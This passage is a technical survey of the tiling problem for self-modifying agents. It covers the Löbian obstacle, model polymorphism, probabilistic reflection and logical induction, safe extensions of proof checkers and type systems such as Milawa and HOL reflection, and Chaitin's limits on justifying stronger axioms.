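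Fallenstein and Soares convert a comparison of two expected utilities over an endless future into a statement of this kind by discounting future rewards, with each reward between 0 and 1. Plan A is then at least as good as plan B exactly when, for every pair of cut-off times, A's rewards up to its cut-off plus the most it could earn afterwards are at least B's rewards up to its own cut-off. A finite calculation can check each comparison if the utilities and discounts are computable. An agent can therefore approve an unlimited series of rewrites on grounds of expected utility.

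Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, later renamed model polymorphism, lets the agent keep exactly the same theory. It adds a symbol κ to the language, which stands for a natural number but leaves open which one. For every statement φ(κ), the theory has the axiom

κ > 0 and □φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1).

So when the theory proves something about κ steps, the agent may conclude that it holds for κ − 1 steps.

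Suppose the agent acts only when it can prove that nothing will go wrong for the next κ steps. Its successor, one step later, will have the same rule and the same theory. If the successor proves that its action is safe for κ steps, the axiom lets the agent conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The agent can check the present step directly, which makes κ steps in all. If κ is 0, the agent has nothing to prove. The agent can therefore approve an identical successor, which can approve another, and so on indefinitely.

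Löb's theorem does not block this, because the axiom yields φ(κ − 1) rather than φ(κ). Applied to the statement 0 = 1, the axiom implies that the theory is consistent if κ is greater than 0, which the theory cannot prove. The axioms also hold whatever number κ stands for. They are trivially true when κ is 0, and if they hold for n, then everything the theory proves is true for n, which is what the axioms for n + 1 require.

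With the same device, the agent presses the button because it cannot prove that waiting is good enough. If the goal is a press within κ steps, κ might be 0, and then only an immediate press would count.

The resulting trust is uneven, as an example in *Vingean Reflection* shows. An agent faces a hard decision and sees a copy of itself, in the same situation, choose an action. The agent can prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions, so it should be able to save time by imitating the copy. An agent that uses model polymorphism cannot do this, because it trusts a copy about later decisions but not about the present one. Waterfall agents cannot either, because they trust only their own successors. They also have to rewrite themselves whenever they examine their own code.

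Memory raises a similar problem. An agent that runs short of storage might write a theorem in a notebook and read it a week later. The agent then knows that it once proved the theorem, but by Löb's theorem it cannot in general infer the theorem from that fact. The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed an agent that acts on "T proves P", or on "T proves that T proves P", as readily as on P. This makes the notebook usable but does not solve the problem of trusting a successor.

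### Replacing proof with probability

Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent theory of this kind cannot define truth for its own language, because it could then form a sentence equivalent to its own falsehood. Paul Christiano suggested replacing truth with probability. In Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), which introduced the idea, the main condition is

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1.

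Here P(φ) is the probability the agent assigns to φ, and the quoted version is a symbol for that probability in the agent's own language. Whenever P(φ) lies strictly inside an interval, the agent is certain that it does, but the agent may never know the exact value.

The sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%" is true if the agent gives it 29%, and false if the agent gives it 30% or more. If the agent knew its own probability exactly, it would know whether the sentence was true and would have to change that probability. Under Christiano's condition, the agent gives the sentence a probability of 30% but cannot tell whether the figure is slightly above or below that. It can still be certain that the figure lies between 29.99% and 30.01%.

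Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz used a fixed-point theorem to prove that suitable probabilities exist, but the proof gives no way to compute them. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had yet shown a self-modifying agent using the theory, so the Löbian obstacle remained. Fallenstein later found that the theory permits a probabilistic form of procrastination. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reproduces this with a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. The device must give probability 1 to some later agent pressing the button, but it may also give probability 0 to each agent pressing it.

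Coherent probabilities do not guarantee good decisions either. A reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined an agent choosing between a guaranteed payoff of 5 and a gamble that pays 10 unless a particular sentence is true. The sentence has probability 0.1, so the gamble is worth 9 on average. Yet the agent can satisfy all of Christiano's conditions and still believe that the sentence would probably be true if it gambled. It then takes the 5, and because it never gambles, nothing corrects the belief.

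In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method that a computer can run. The algorithm sets prices between 0 and 1 on logical sentences and revises them each day. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true, so the price serves as a probability. Traders, which are fast programs, buy and sell at these prices. The algorithm sets the prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the market kept pricing an easily recognised family of theorems at 0.6, a trader could profit without limit by buying them, so the prices must rise.

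Traders can also bet on the market's own future prices. Suppose today's market prices a sentence at only 0.5, conditional on its price next year being above 0.9. If such mistakes kept occurring, a trader could profit from them, so they must die out. In the long run, the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of at least about 0.9, conditional on its future self doing so. It also becomes confident that T has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a billion symbols, or than any other length it can compute. Its probability that T contains no contradiction at all stays below 1 forever, so this confidence does not conflict with Gödel's theorem.

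This is close to the trust that step 3 required, but it holds only in the limit. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, note that such a reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything. The original algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it finds its prices by brute-force search. The future self that the reasoner learns to trust is a later stage of the same algorithm in the same language, so the theorem would not apply if the sensor agent replaced its market with a different estimator.

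### Agents that do not want to change

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of decisions rather than proofs. In their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, so such trust might be easier to establish for agents that maximise expected utility.

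Their agents follow updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. In one version, the agent starts by choosing a complete policy, which specifies an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that only outward behaviour affects utility. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions at the outset and so never has to trust a later self.

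In the other version, the agent chooses one action at a time and does not know what it will choose later. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must pick red or green twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to pick red the other time, it will pick red this time too. Demski and colleagues assume that such failures don't occur, that the agent knows its own decision rule, and that each self-modification changes its response to only one observation. Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

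The proof needs one more assumption, which they admit is strong. The agent must expect its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option it could pick out now. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up, works out what happens when the agent's estimate is too low by some amount ε. The error doesn't grow in the proof, so a self-modification can look better than it should by at most ε. If the sensor agent undervalued its later forecasts by a tenth of a bit, it might approve an edit that appeared to gain a tenth of a bit but gained nothing. Such edits stop looking attractive only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, in every situation that an edit could affect.

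These theorems are less useful to an agent that has good reason to change. They assume that only outward behaviour matters, which excludes the benefit of a faster entropy estimator, because that benefit lies in how the agent computes. Demski and colleagues also doubt that an agent could ever learn whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences. They hope to extend their results to agents that are uncertain about their own computations, starting from a modified form of logical induction, but this extension is still conjecture.

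*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) continues work on the logical version of the problem. It describes a program that accepts only provably safe successors but fails to prove its own safety. With a small change, the program can trust itself.

### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Some machine-learning researchers doubt that any of this will affect a real system. People predict their own behaviour reasonably well without proving that their reasoning is sound. Engineers prove facts about programs every day, despite Rice's theorem. A self-modifying agent also chooses its own successor, so it can choose one that is easy to check. For example, it might divide the possible states of the world into a few thousand groups, list every move between groups that the new program could cause, and confirm that none leads to a bad group.

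The usual reply is that these methods verify a program by tracing what it does. That works for a new forecasting routine, but it is much harder for a successor that will design its own successor, and so on. The first agent cannot trace the behaviour of the millionth, which may use principles that the first does not understand. It has to argue instead that each version will judge the next one correctly, and Löb's theorem blocks this step.

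Defenders of this research also stress that a long series of changes demands great confidence in each one. If each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a million changes bring the total chance to about 63%. To keep the total below 1% over a billion changes, the chance per change would have to be about one in a hundred billion. Neither human judgement nor a test on sample problems can establish a figure that low. Yudkowsky argues that proofs can, because a proof from true axioms adds no new chance of error at each step. He limits the claim to the early stages of self-modification and to changes that could be catastrophic, such as those to the code that interprets the agent's goals. He also concedes that first-order logic, which the tiling paper uses, is poorly suited to most of the world outside a computer chip.

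This reply is convincing for changes to the approval rule itself, where one mistake can corrupt every later decision, but weaker for changes to the rest of the agent. If the sensor agent keeps its verifier fixed and edits only its forecasts, it never has to prove that the verifier's logic is sound, and a bad forecast adds some bits of loss until the next edit.

Programming languages that let a running program change the meaning of its own instructions have long been hard to analyse formally. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring a proof with every such change, so that engineers can establish properties of the whole system even as it changes. She thinks progress in verification and language models makes this worth revisiting, and that it could offer new ways to organise self-improving systems.

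## Which changes to its type system can a reasoner certify from within?

How much an agent can prove about a change to its type system depends on what the change adds to its logic. A conservative extension enlarges the language or theory but proves no new statement expressible in the old language. A strengthening lets the agent prove statements in the old language that it could not prove before. An agent can also drop types or give them new meanings.

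| Change | Example for the sensor agent | What the agent can certify |
|---|---|---|
| defining a type from existing ones | even numbers from 0 to 254 | any old-language statement it will prove was already provable |
| adding a type that strengthens the logic | a type whose members are all its present types | not even that the new theory is consistent |
| dropping a type | deleting the even numbers | it will prove nothing new, though it may lose theorems |
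| reinterpreting a type | "temperature" now means Fahrenheit | old theorems survive translation, if it can supply a translation |

### Types that the old language can already define

Higher-order logic (HOL) is a typed logic used by a family of proof assistants. Like a refinement type, a newly defined type in HOL adds a condition to an existing type. Every type in HOL has at least one member, so before the sensor agent can define a type for the even numbers from 0 to 254, it must prove that its old type contains an even number, such as 0.

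The agent can translate any statement about the new type back into the old language. For example, "half of every even number is a whole number" becomes "for every number n, if n is even, then half of n is a whole number". The new type makes statements shorter but doesn't make any more of them provable. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) builds on machine-checked proofs that HOL's rules for definitions are sound. If an interpretation makes the old theory true, some extension of it also makes the theory with the new definition true, which is not guaranteed when the agent adds a new axiom.

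The sensor agent can't infer from a definition of the even numbers that its sensor sends only even numbers. That claim is an axiom about the world, and a reading of 37 would refute it.

A careless definition can also make the agent's logic inconsistent. If the agent could define f by f(x) = f(x) + 1, then f(0) would equal f(0) + 1, which contradicts arithmetic. The theorem prover Milawa therefore accepts a recursive definition only with a proof that the function halts on every input, as Davis and Myreen (2015) explain in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*.

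### A type of all types

Suppose the agent wants to prove that any type with n members has an entropy of at most log₂ n bits. It needs a variable that ranges over types, so it adds a type called Type that contains every type. Since Type is also a type, the agent makes it a member of itself, and can then prove any statement, true or false.

The logician Jean-Yves Girard found the contradiction in 1972 by adapting the Burali-Forti paradox from set theory. In outline, it runs as follows.

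1. Call an ordering well-founded if it has no endless descending chain. The natural numbers are well-founded, but the integers are not, because −1, −2, −3 and so on never ends.
2. Let W be the type of all well-founded orderings. Rank A below B if A fits inside the part of B that lies below some member of B.
3. This ranking is well-founded. An endless descent through W would produce an endless descent inside the first ordering in the chain.
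4. Every well-founded ordering A ranks below W. To see this, match each member a of A with the part of A below a. Each such part is an ordering that ranks below A, so A fits inside the part of W that lies below A.
5. Because Type contains itself, W is one of the orderings that W ranks. By step 4, W ranks below W. The chain W, W, W and so on then descends forever, which contradicts step 3.

Hurkens (1995), in *A simplification of Girard's paradox*, gives a shorter version, which proves and disproves that a single object is well-founded.

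A type system can be inconsistent even if no type contains itself. *Y is not typable in λU* (Geuvers and Verkoelen, 2025) recounts that Girard derived his paradox in System U, which extends higher-order logic but permits fewer types than a system in which Type contains itself. Thierry Coquand later showed that an even more restricted version, System U⁻, is also inconsistent.

Judging a new type by how natural it looks is therefore risky for an agent. ionathan.ch's *An Analysis of An Analysis of Girard's Paradox* (2021) observes that many innocent-looking features make a type theory inconsistent, sometimes only in combination. For example, the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, has an optional setting that lets a type in the collection Set refer to all of Set, including itself. Rocq Prover's *Library Coq.Logic.Hurkens*, which contains a machine-checked version of the paradox, states that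 combining this setting with classical logic in Set makes Coq inconsistent. Software bugs can have the same effect. Coq's test file *universes-buraliforti-redef.v* preserves a variant of the Burali-Forti paradox that a beta version accepted because of one.

### How Milawa certifies a richer checker

Jared Davis's theorem prover Milawa shows how an agent can extend its rules of inference safely. *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes its eleven levels of proof checkers. Level 1 accepts only the most primitive steps of the logic, and its code is short enough for people to inspect. At Level 11, a single step can carry out a series of proof-search tactics. Milawa's logic is untyped, so its checkers correspond to the part of the agent's type system that governs inference.

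Milawa has a command that replaces the current checker with a new one. Before it will run, the user must prove a fidelity claim:

if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then Level 1 accepts some proof of φ.

For example, Level 2 can go from "A or B" to "B or A" in one step. Level 1 has no such rule, but it can add "not A, or A" and combine the two statements into "B or A" with a rule called cut. Davis wrote a function that turns any proof of "A or B" into a Level 1 proof of "B or A", and proved that its output is always valid. Level 2 can then take the short step without running the function because, as Davis's supervisor Moore explains in *Milawa*, Davis proved that the low-level proof exists.

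Level 1 checks the fidelity proof for Level 2, Level 2 checks the one for Level 3, and so on. Davis used Level 11 to find these proofs before anyone had reason to trust it. He then had each proof translated into steps that the level below could check, so an error at Level 11 could not get a false claim accepted.

Davis and Myreen measured the gain on a theorem about Milawa's own routine for evaluating expressions. The sizes are counts of pairs, the units from which Milawa builds its data.

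| Level | Size of proof (millions of pairs) | Time to build | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,289 | 1 h 44 min | 8 h 44 min |
| 4 | 1,117 | 38 min | 47 min |
| 7 | 222 | 13 min | 31 min |
| 9 | 129 | 2 min 47 s | 7 min 20 s |
| 11 | 27 | 8 s | 2 min 43 s |

Attempts to build a Level 1 proof failed even with more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The proofs that certify all levels of the ladder contain 13,563 theorems and take up 8.4 gigabytes, and checking them took five days on the most trustworthy version of the system. An agent would do this work once and then save time on every later proof.

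Given unlimited time and memory, Level 1 could prove every theorem that Level 11 proves. But a bounded reasoner can't prove a theorem whose shortest proof doesn't fit in its memory, so a conservative change can still greatly increase what it knows. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Fallenstein and Kumar cite a 1995 survey by John Harrison, who found no case where this kind of reflection made an otherwise infeasible proof feasible, though he accepted that it could make proofs much faster. Milawa may not be the counterexample it appears to be, because part of its difficulty comes from storing every proof in full, whereas provers in the HOL family can discard each step once they have checked it.

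Löb's theorem does not block any of this, because the fidelity claim only compares two checkers and does not state that whatever Level 1 proves is true. Davis writes that having a prover verify its own fidelity would be like asking someone "Do you ever lie?", so trust in Level 1 has to come from elsewhere.

Davis and Myreen used a different proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 1,700-line kernel follows the logic, and that the 8,200 machine instructions beneath the kernel run it correctly. Their proof does not cover the hardware or a small program that allocates memory and handles input and output. Kumar (2016) describes a similarly verified kernel for HOL itself.

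### Dropping and reinterpreting types

Davis and Myreen remark that installing a checker that accepts no proofs would be perfectly safe but useless. A fidelity claim guarantees that the new checker adds no errors, but doesn't limit how many theorems are lost. If the sensor agent deletes its type of even numbers, it can easily certify that it will prove nothing new. To be sure of keeping the theorems it relies on, it also needs a proof that the new system still proves them.

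Changing what a type means is harder to certify because a fidelity claim compares formulas by their spelling. Suppose the agent uses its assumptions about the sensor to prove that "the temperature stays below 60", and then redefines temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The formula looks the same but now means something different and probably false.

The agent should instead supply a translation that turns "below 60" into "below 140", and prove the translation of each old axiom in the new system. If the translation also respects the rules of inference, every old theorem carries over. This works for a change of units because an exact conversion exists. An agent that replaces "temperature" with a concept that only roughly matches it has no such translation.

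### Adding one more universe

The usual way to avoid Girard's paradox is a hierarchy of universes, which are types whose members are types. Type₀ contains ordinary types such as the numbers, Type₁ contains Type₀, and so on. No universe contains itself. An ordering of all the well-founded orderings in Type₀ belongs to Type₁ rather than Type₀, so step 5 of the paradox fails.

The sensor agent can now prove its theorem about entropy for all types in Type₀. But the new universe also strengthens its logic. Inside Type₁, the agent can build a model of its old type system and prove that the old system never derives 0 = 1. Since numbers can encode proofs, the old language could already express this claim in arithmetic, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the old system could not prove it.

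For the same reason, the agent cannot certify the new universe before adding it. Any contradiction in the old system would also be a contradiction in the enlarged one, so if the old system could prove the enlarged one consistent, it would also prove its own consistency. An agent with two universes can certify a successor with one, but not a successor with two or three.

### Reflection in higher-order logic

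Fallenstein and Kumar built a working version of this relationship in HOL4 by placing one copy of HOL inside another. Inner HOL is a collection of formulas and proofs, and outer HOL is the system used to reason about them. They wanted to prove, in outer HOL, statements of the form "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ". The method has four steps.

1. Assume that outer HOL has a type, μ, large enough to serve as a universe of sets for inner HOL.
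2. Use μ to build a model of inner HOL. Earlier work by Kumar and others showed that whatever inner HOL proves is true in all its models.
3. For the particular formula φ, have a program generate a proof that φ means the same in this model as it does in outer HOL.
4. Conclude that if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in the model and therefore true in outer HOL.

In step 1, Fallenstein and Kumar go beyond the ordinary axioms of HOL by assuming that the size of μ is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. This is an uncountable size that one cannot reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than μ smaller sets. Set theorists often study this assumption, but they cannot prove it from their standard axioms if those axioms are consistent.

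The formula φ must not mention μ, because μ cannot hold a copy of itself. Fallenstein and Kumar considered passing their assumption about μ down to inner HOL, but their program would then require μ to be smaller than itself. Inner HOL can use an assumption of n nested inaccessible cardinals only if outer HOL assumes n + 1.

They apply this to an operating system that may replace any part of itself, including the part that approves replacements, but must never overwrite a certain file. To allow any number of replacements, they use model polymorphism, which lets an agent trust a successor for one step fewer than the agent itself needs. This requires assuming in outer HOL that there are towers of inaccessible cardinals of every finite height. A Mahlo cardinal, a still larger infinity, would guarantee a model in which this assumption holds.

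Milawa accepts a new checker only if it proves nothing the old one could not. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest a version of HOL that would instead require a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true. Such a system could approve some strengthenings, but only those already covered by its assumptions about large cardinals. They leave this for future work, along with applying their method to a program that really modifies itself. MIRI adds in its announcement of the result, *New paper* (2015), that the implementation ran into difficulties the theory had not revealed, mainly because HOL allows formulas with type variables.

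In *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the external reviewer calls the work, as far as they know, the first general-purpose mechanised logic to support arbitrarily deep towers of such reasoning. But the reviewer points out that it includes no case study of a self-updating program. It also seems to lack a proof checker that can run inside HOL, which such a program would need.

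Two internal reviewers doubted that the problem would matter for real AI systems, which they expected to rely on probabilistic or heuristic reasoning rather than proof. One proposed simpler solutions, such as adding enough reflection axioms for a fixed number of successors, or letting a system improve separate modules as long as each keeps some weak properties. The second idea would suit the sensor agent well if each new forecasting module only has to output valid probabilities, because the agent can check this without certifying the module's logic. It would not help an agent that wants to replace the checker itself.

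### Programs that represent themselves

An agent that edits its own programs has to handle them as data. If it stores them as plain text, an edit can easily produce text that is not a valid program. A typed representation avoids this by giving the code of any program of type A the type Exp A. An editing routine with return type Exp A can then return only code for a program of type A. A typed self-interpreter, written in the same language, converts this code back into the program.

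For a long time, representing a typed language seemed to require an endless series of richer languages. In 1991 Frank Pfenning and Peter Lee could represent System F, a lambda calculus whose programs can take types as inputs, only in a larger language called F-omega. Representing F-omega seemed to require a still larger language.

In *Self-Representation in Girard's System U*, Brown and Palsberg (2015) ended the regress with a language that can represent itself. Their representation supports a self-interpreter, a test of a program's structure, and a transformation that makes a program's order of evaluation explicit. Each can be applied to its own code.

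System U is inconsistent, so every proposition has a proof in it. Geuvers and Verkoelen note that type checking in System U still always finishes. An agent could therefore check a System U proof without error and learn nothing about whether its conclusion is true. A reader on the forum LessWrong thought that System U might be a powerful language for writing self-optimising AI, and others replied, correctly, that it was useful for programming but not for logic.

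The paradox yields a family of programs L₀, L₁, L₂, … such that Lₙ f equals f(Lₙ₊₁ f). Programmers can use these to repeat an operation without limit, so System U can compute anything a computer can.

F-omega is a better candidate for a proof language because it is consistent and all its programs halt. *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presents a self-interpreter for F-omega, which a classic argument had seemed to rule out. Suppose an interpreter u always halts and can run every program in a language whose programs all halt. Define p(x) = u(x, x) + 1. If p belongs to the language, running p on its own code gives p(p) = p(p) + 1, which is impossible. The argument fails for F-omega because p uses x both as a program and as that program's input, and the type checker can reject such a definition.

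Ding and Zhang (2024), in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited*, show that the barrier returns if the interpreter has to do its own type checking. They consider an F-omega program that takes any program's code as a number and returns either that program's result or an error message. If F-omega can also join two pieces of code, the old contradiction reappears, so no such interpreter exists. An agent that receives proposed successors as plain text therefore could not write a single F-omega program of this kind to check and run them all.

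The strength of the F-omega result also depends on how a self-interpreter is defined. In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016), on the blog Mathematics and Computation, Andrej Bauer met the same conditions in a much weaker language, but he admits that he did so by abusing the definition and asks for a better one.

A commenter on Bauer's post noticed that a self-interpreter looks like a proof of consistency. If types are propositions, a program of type Exp P → P turns a representation of a proof of P into a proof of P. This resembles □P → P, which Löb's theorem rules out as a general principle. Since F-omega is consistent, at least one assumption of Löb's proof must fail for these typed representations. So a self-interpreter lets an agent run its own code safely but doesn't establish that the agent's logic is sound.

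In *A meta-probabilistic-programming language*, Warrell, Potapov and colleagues (2022) want an AI system to learn its own logic as well as facts about the world. A running program in their language can change how its types relate to one another. The language can express pure type systems, a large family that includes the inconsistent System U⁻. An agent using the language would still need a way to tell sound systems from unsound ones.

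### An agent that keeps every proof

Miëtek Bak took a more cautious approach in an unfinished draft, *Strongly-normalising agents* (2015). Bak's agents use a language in which types can depend on values and every program halts. An agent accepts a proposition only when it has a proof, and each successor must keep every proof its predecessor had. An agent that receives a proof from another agent can create a successor that includes it. The successor's program must also score at least as high as the current program by the current agent's values.

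No successor therefore rejects a proposition that an earlier version accepted. The design avoids the Löbian obstacle because an agent never relies on a proof it doesn't have. But this also prevents the agent from approving a successor on the grounds that all the successor's future proofs will be sound. The design has two other limits: a bounded agent would eventually run out of memory for its growing collection of proofs, and the language never changes.

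The draft stops where Bak was going to explain how an agent reflects on its own values and those of others. That part of the draft contains only a note to explain the problem with a type of all types and to introduce a hierarchy of universes. With such a hierarchy, an agent could model agents that use only its lower universes, but not one that uses all of its universes.

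## Can experience justify stronger axioms?

An agent cannot prove that a stronger logic is consistent, so any good reason to adopt one must come from outside its current proofs, and experience is an obvious source. Mathematicians trust ordinary arithmetic partly because long use has never produced a contradiction, and an agent could gather similar evidence by running programs and watching what they do. It is hard to say how far such evidence supports a claim that the agent cannot prove.

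### What a theory cannot prove about complexity

In the early 1970s, Gregory Chaitin found a limit on every consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. For each such theory T, there is a number L such that T does not prove K(x) > L for any string x.

1. Write a program that goes through T's proofs in order, looking for one that ends in "K(x) > L" for some particular string x. If it finds one, it prints x and stops.
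2. The program must contain T's axioms, a proof checker and the number L. The axioms and checker take a fixed number of bits, while L takes at most about 2 log₂ L. For a large enough L, the whole program is shorter than L bits.
3. If the program ever printed a string x, then K(x) would be less than L.
4. T can verify any computation that finishes, so it would also prove that K(x) is less than L, which contradicts the proof the program found.
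5. Since T is consistent, no such proof exists.

Suppose the sensor agent's axioms and proof checker take 10,000 bits. Then L is only a few dozen bits larger. If the 128 even values are equally likely, a year of readings contains about 3.7 million bits, and almost every such record has a complexity close to that. The agent cannot prove that any particular record has a complexity above about 10,030 bits, so it cannot certify that the record is incompressible. This limit is separate from the statistical limits on estimating entropy.

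The theorem limits only proofs of statements that assert high complexity. T still proves x = x for every string x, including a random string a million bits long, so the popular summary that ten kilograms of axioms cannot prove a twenty-kilogram theorem is misleading. Axioms that take longer to describe are not necessarily stronger, either. Adding x = x for that million-bit string to T as an axiom makes T much longer to describe but gives it no new theorems.

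### Omega

Chaitin also defined a number, Omega, whose binary digits encode which programs halt. Take a universal machine on which no program is the beginning of another. Then

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p that halts.

This is the probability that the machine halts if coin tosses supply the bits of its program.

Anyone who knew the first n binary digits of Ω could work out which programs of up to n bits halt. Suppose n = 3 and Ω begins 0.101 in binary, so it lies between 5/8 and 6/8. Run all programs in parallel, and add 2^(−|p|) to a total whenever a program p halts. The total climbs towards Ω, so it eventually reaches 5/8. If a program of three bits or fewer halted after that, it would add at least 1/8 and bring the total to 6/8 or more, which is above Ω. So any program of three bits or fewer that is still running when the total reaches 5/8 will never halt.

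An agent could use these digits to work out which theories it could safely adopt. A program that searches for a contradiction in a theory halts only if the theory is inconsistent. If the program is 12,000 bits long, the first 12,000 digits of Ω are enough to determine whether the theory is consistent, although the calculation could take far longer than any computer will last. But a theory whose theorems are all true can prove only about as many digits of Ω as its own description has bits, because if it could prove many more, it could also prove that particular strings have a complexity above L.

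### A plan to grow by learning

In his 1938 doctoral thesis, Alan Turing studied ordinal logics, which strengthen a theory in stages. The first theory, T₀, is arithmetic. T₁ adds the axiom that T₀ is consistent, T₂ adds that T₁ is consistent, and so on. T_ω combines all the finite stages, and T_ω+1 adds that T_ω is consistent. Turing proved that for every program that never halts, some version of T_ω+1 proves that it never halts.

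The new axiom has different versions because it has to refer to T_ω through a program that lists its axioms, and many programs produce the same list. In a simplified form of Turing's trick, the program lists the axioms of T_ω but would add 0 = 1 if p ever halted. The axiom that this list is consistent then implies that p never halts. But the agent must already know that p never halts to know that the program lists only the axioms of T_ω.

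An informal proposal on an online forum combined Turing's stages with Chaitin's theorem in a plan for self-improvement. Its author used the Curry–Howard correspondence between programs and proofs to measure both programs and axioms in kilograms. An agent starts as a 10 kg program and gathers 10 kg of knowledge about the world. With 20 kg in all, it can prove general theorems about a 12 kg agent, including what that agent's goals will be and whether its reasoning is sound. It then shuts down and restarts as the 12 kg agent, which inherits the data. The 12 kg figure is only illustrative, since the real one depends on the constants in Chaitin's theorem. The author hoped that the new agent's stronger mathematics would let it learn more from the same amount of data, so that the cycle could repeat.

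One reader questioned the claim that a large enough theory can decide halting for all programs up to some size. For any size, there is a machine that does this with a table of answers, but nobody has a general way to find it. The table can be stored compactly. There are up to about a million programs of at most 20 bits, and the first 20 binary digits of Ω are enough to work out whether each one halts. The author replied that the agent would discover such theories by learning its way up Turing's stages, but admitted that formalising this was the tough part. In admitting this, the author conceded the objection, because the plan needed a procedure for finding those theories.

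An agent that sees a program halt learns a lower bound on Ω. An upper bound requires knowing that some programs never halt, which the agent can't learn by running them for a finite time. No computable source can list exactly the programs that never halt, because the agent could then solve the halting problem by running any program while waiting for it to appear on the list.

The author answered that finite data would cover only finitely many programs. This saves the plan from contradicting Turing's proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, but it doesn't explain where the missing information would come from. A billion temperature readings may contain billions of bits without helping the agent determine whether a particular program halts, so data isn't interchangeable with an equal amount of axioms.

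A third reader thought the handover was pointless, because if the 20 kg agent can prove that the 12 kg agent reasons correctly, it is already the more powerful of the two. In this reader's view, the real upgrade happened when the 20 kg agent learned from the data. The author replied that the original agent learns slowly because it compresses data poorly, and that its successor would learn faster.

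The reply justifies the handover as a gain in speed rather than in logical strength. A faster successor can be worth having even if it proves nothing new in principle, as with Milawa's higher levels. The agent's logic grew stronger earlier, when the agent started using what it had learned as premises in its proofs. The proposal has no rule for when the agent may do that.

### Betting that a program will never halt

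As a fallback, the author gave up certainty and argued that if a program has run for a very long time and seems stuck in an ever-growing recursion, the agent has some reason to believe it will never halt. A sceptic objected that busy beavers, which run longer than any other halting program of their size, behave the same way before they stop. Among two-symbol Turing machines with five states, the record holder halts after 47,176,870 steps. One with six states halts only after more than 10^10^…^10 steps, with fifteen tens in the tower.

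Cristian Calude and Michael Stay published a more careful version of the idea in 2008. Suppose a 100-bit program halts after t steps, where t is a 150-bit number. A second program can print t by running the first and counting its steps, so t has a description of little more than 100 bits. Very few 150-bit numbers can be compressed that much, so very few can be the halting time of a 100-bit program.

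A sparse set of times can still have high probability, so Calude and Stay also assume a computable probability distribution over running times. The agent can then calculate how long to run a program before its chance of ever halting falls below any chosen level.

In 2018 Calude and Monica Dumitrescu built an anytime algorithm on similar assumptions, meaning one that can be interrupted whenever the user likes and gives more reliable answers the longer it runs. They used probability distributions over halting programs, based on how long those programs run. If the user accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, the algorithm finds a cut-off time by which 99.9% of halting programs should have stopped. It then runs the program in question and, if the program is still running at the cut-off, reports that it never halts.

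The error rate is the chance of missing a program that halts. To find the chance that a program still running will eventually halt, the agent also needs to know how common halting programs are. If half of all programs halt, that chance is again about one in a thousand.

No computable distribution of running times can be accurate for programs of every length. If an agent could compute the true distribution for a random N-bit program, it could find a time after which the chance of halting was below 2⁻ᴺ. Each N-bit program has probability 2⁻ᴺ, so none could halt after that time, and the agent would have solved the halting problem. Any distribution it can compute must therefore give too little weight to some very late halts.

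The assumption is even less reliable when somebody chooses the program. If the cut-off is a million steps, anyone who knows this can write a program that counts to a million and one and then stops. An agent can fool itself similarly. Suppose it wants an axiom that would let it approve a promising rewrite, so it tries many candidates and discards those in which it finds a contradiction. If any of the remaining candidates are inconsistent, their contradictions are ones its search was bad at finding. The agent can therefore infer little from a distribution over random programs about a search for contradictions in a theory it selected this way.

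How much error is acceptable depends on how the agent uses the answer. A compiler that wrongly assumes a loop never ends may produce one faulty program. But if the agent adds "p never halts" as an axiom and p does halt, its theory becomes inconsistent, because it can also prove that p halts. The agent can avoid this by assigning the claim a high probability instead of adding it as an axiom.

### How much a long search for contradictions is worth

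Suppose the sensor agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a new axiom would make its theory inconsistent. It searches for a contradiction for a year and finds none. If the search had a 99% chance of finding any contradiction that exists, the chance of inconsistency falls to about 0.1%. If the search had only a 20% chance, it falls to about 8%. The agent cannot tell from the length of the search alone how likely the search was to find a contradiction.

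A blind search for contradictions provides almost no evidence, because it faces the same astronomical number of candidates that can make a Gödel machine's search slow. Contradictions can also be very long. If the new axiom is "p never halts" and p does halt, no computable function of p's length gives a general limit on the length of the shortest contradiction. Such a limit would let the agent decide whether any given program halts by checking all proofs up to that length.

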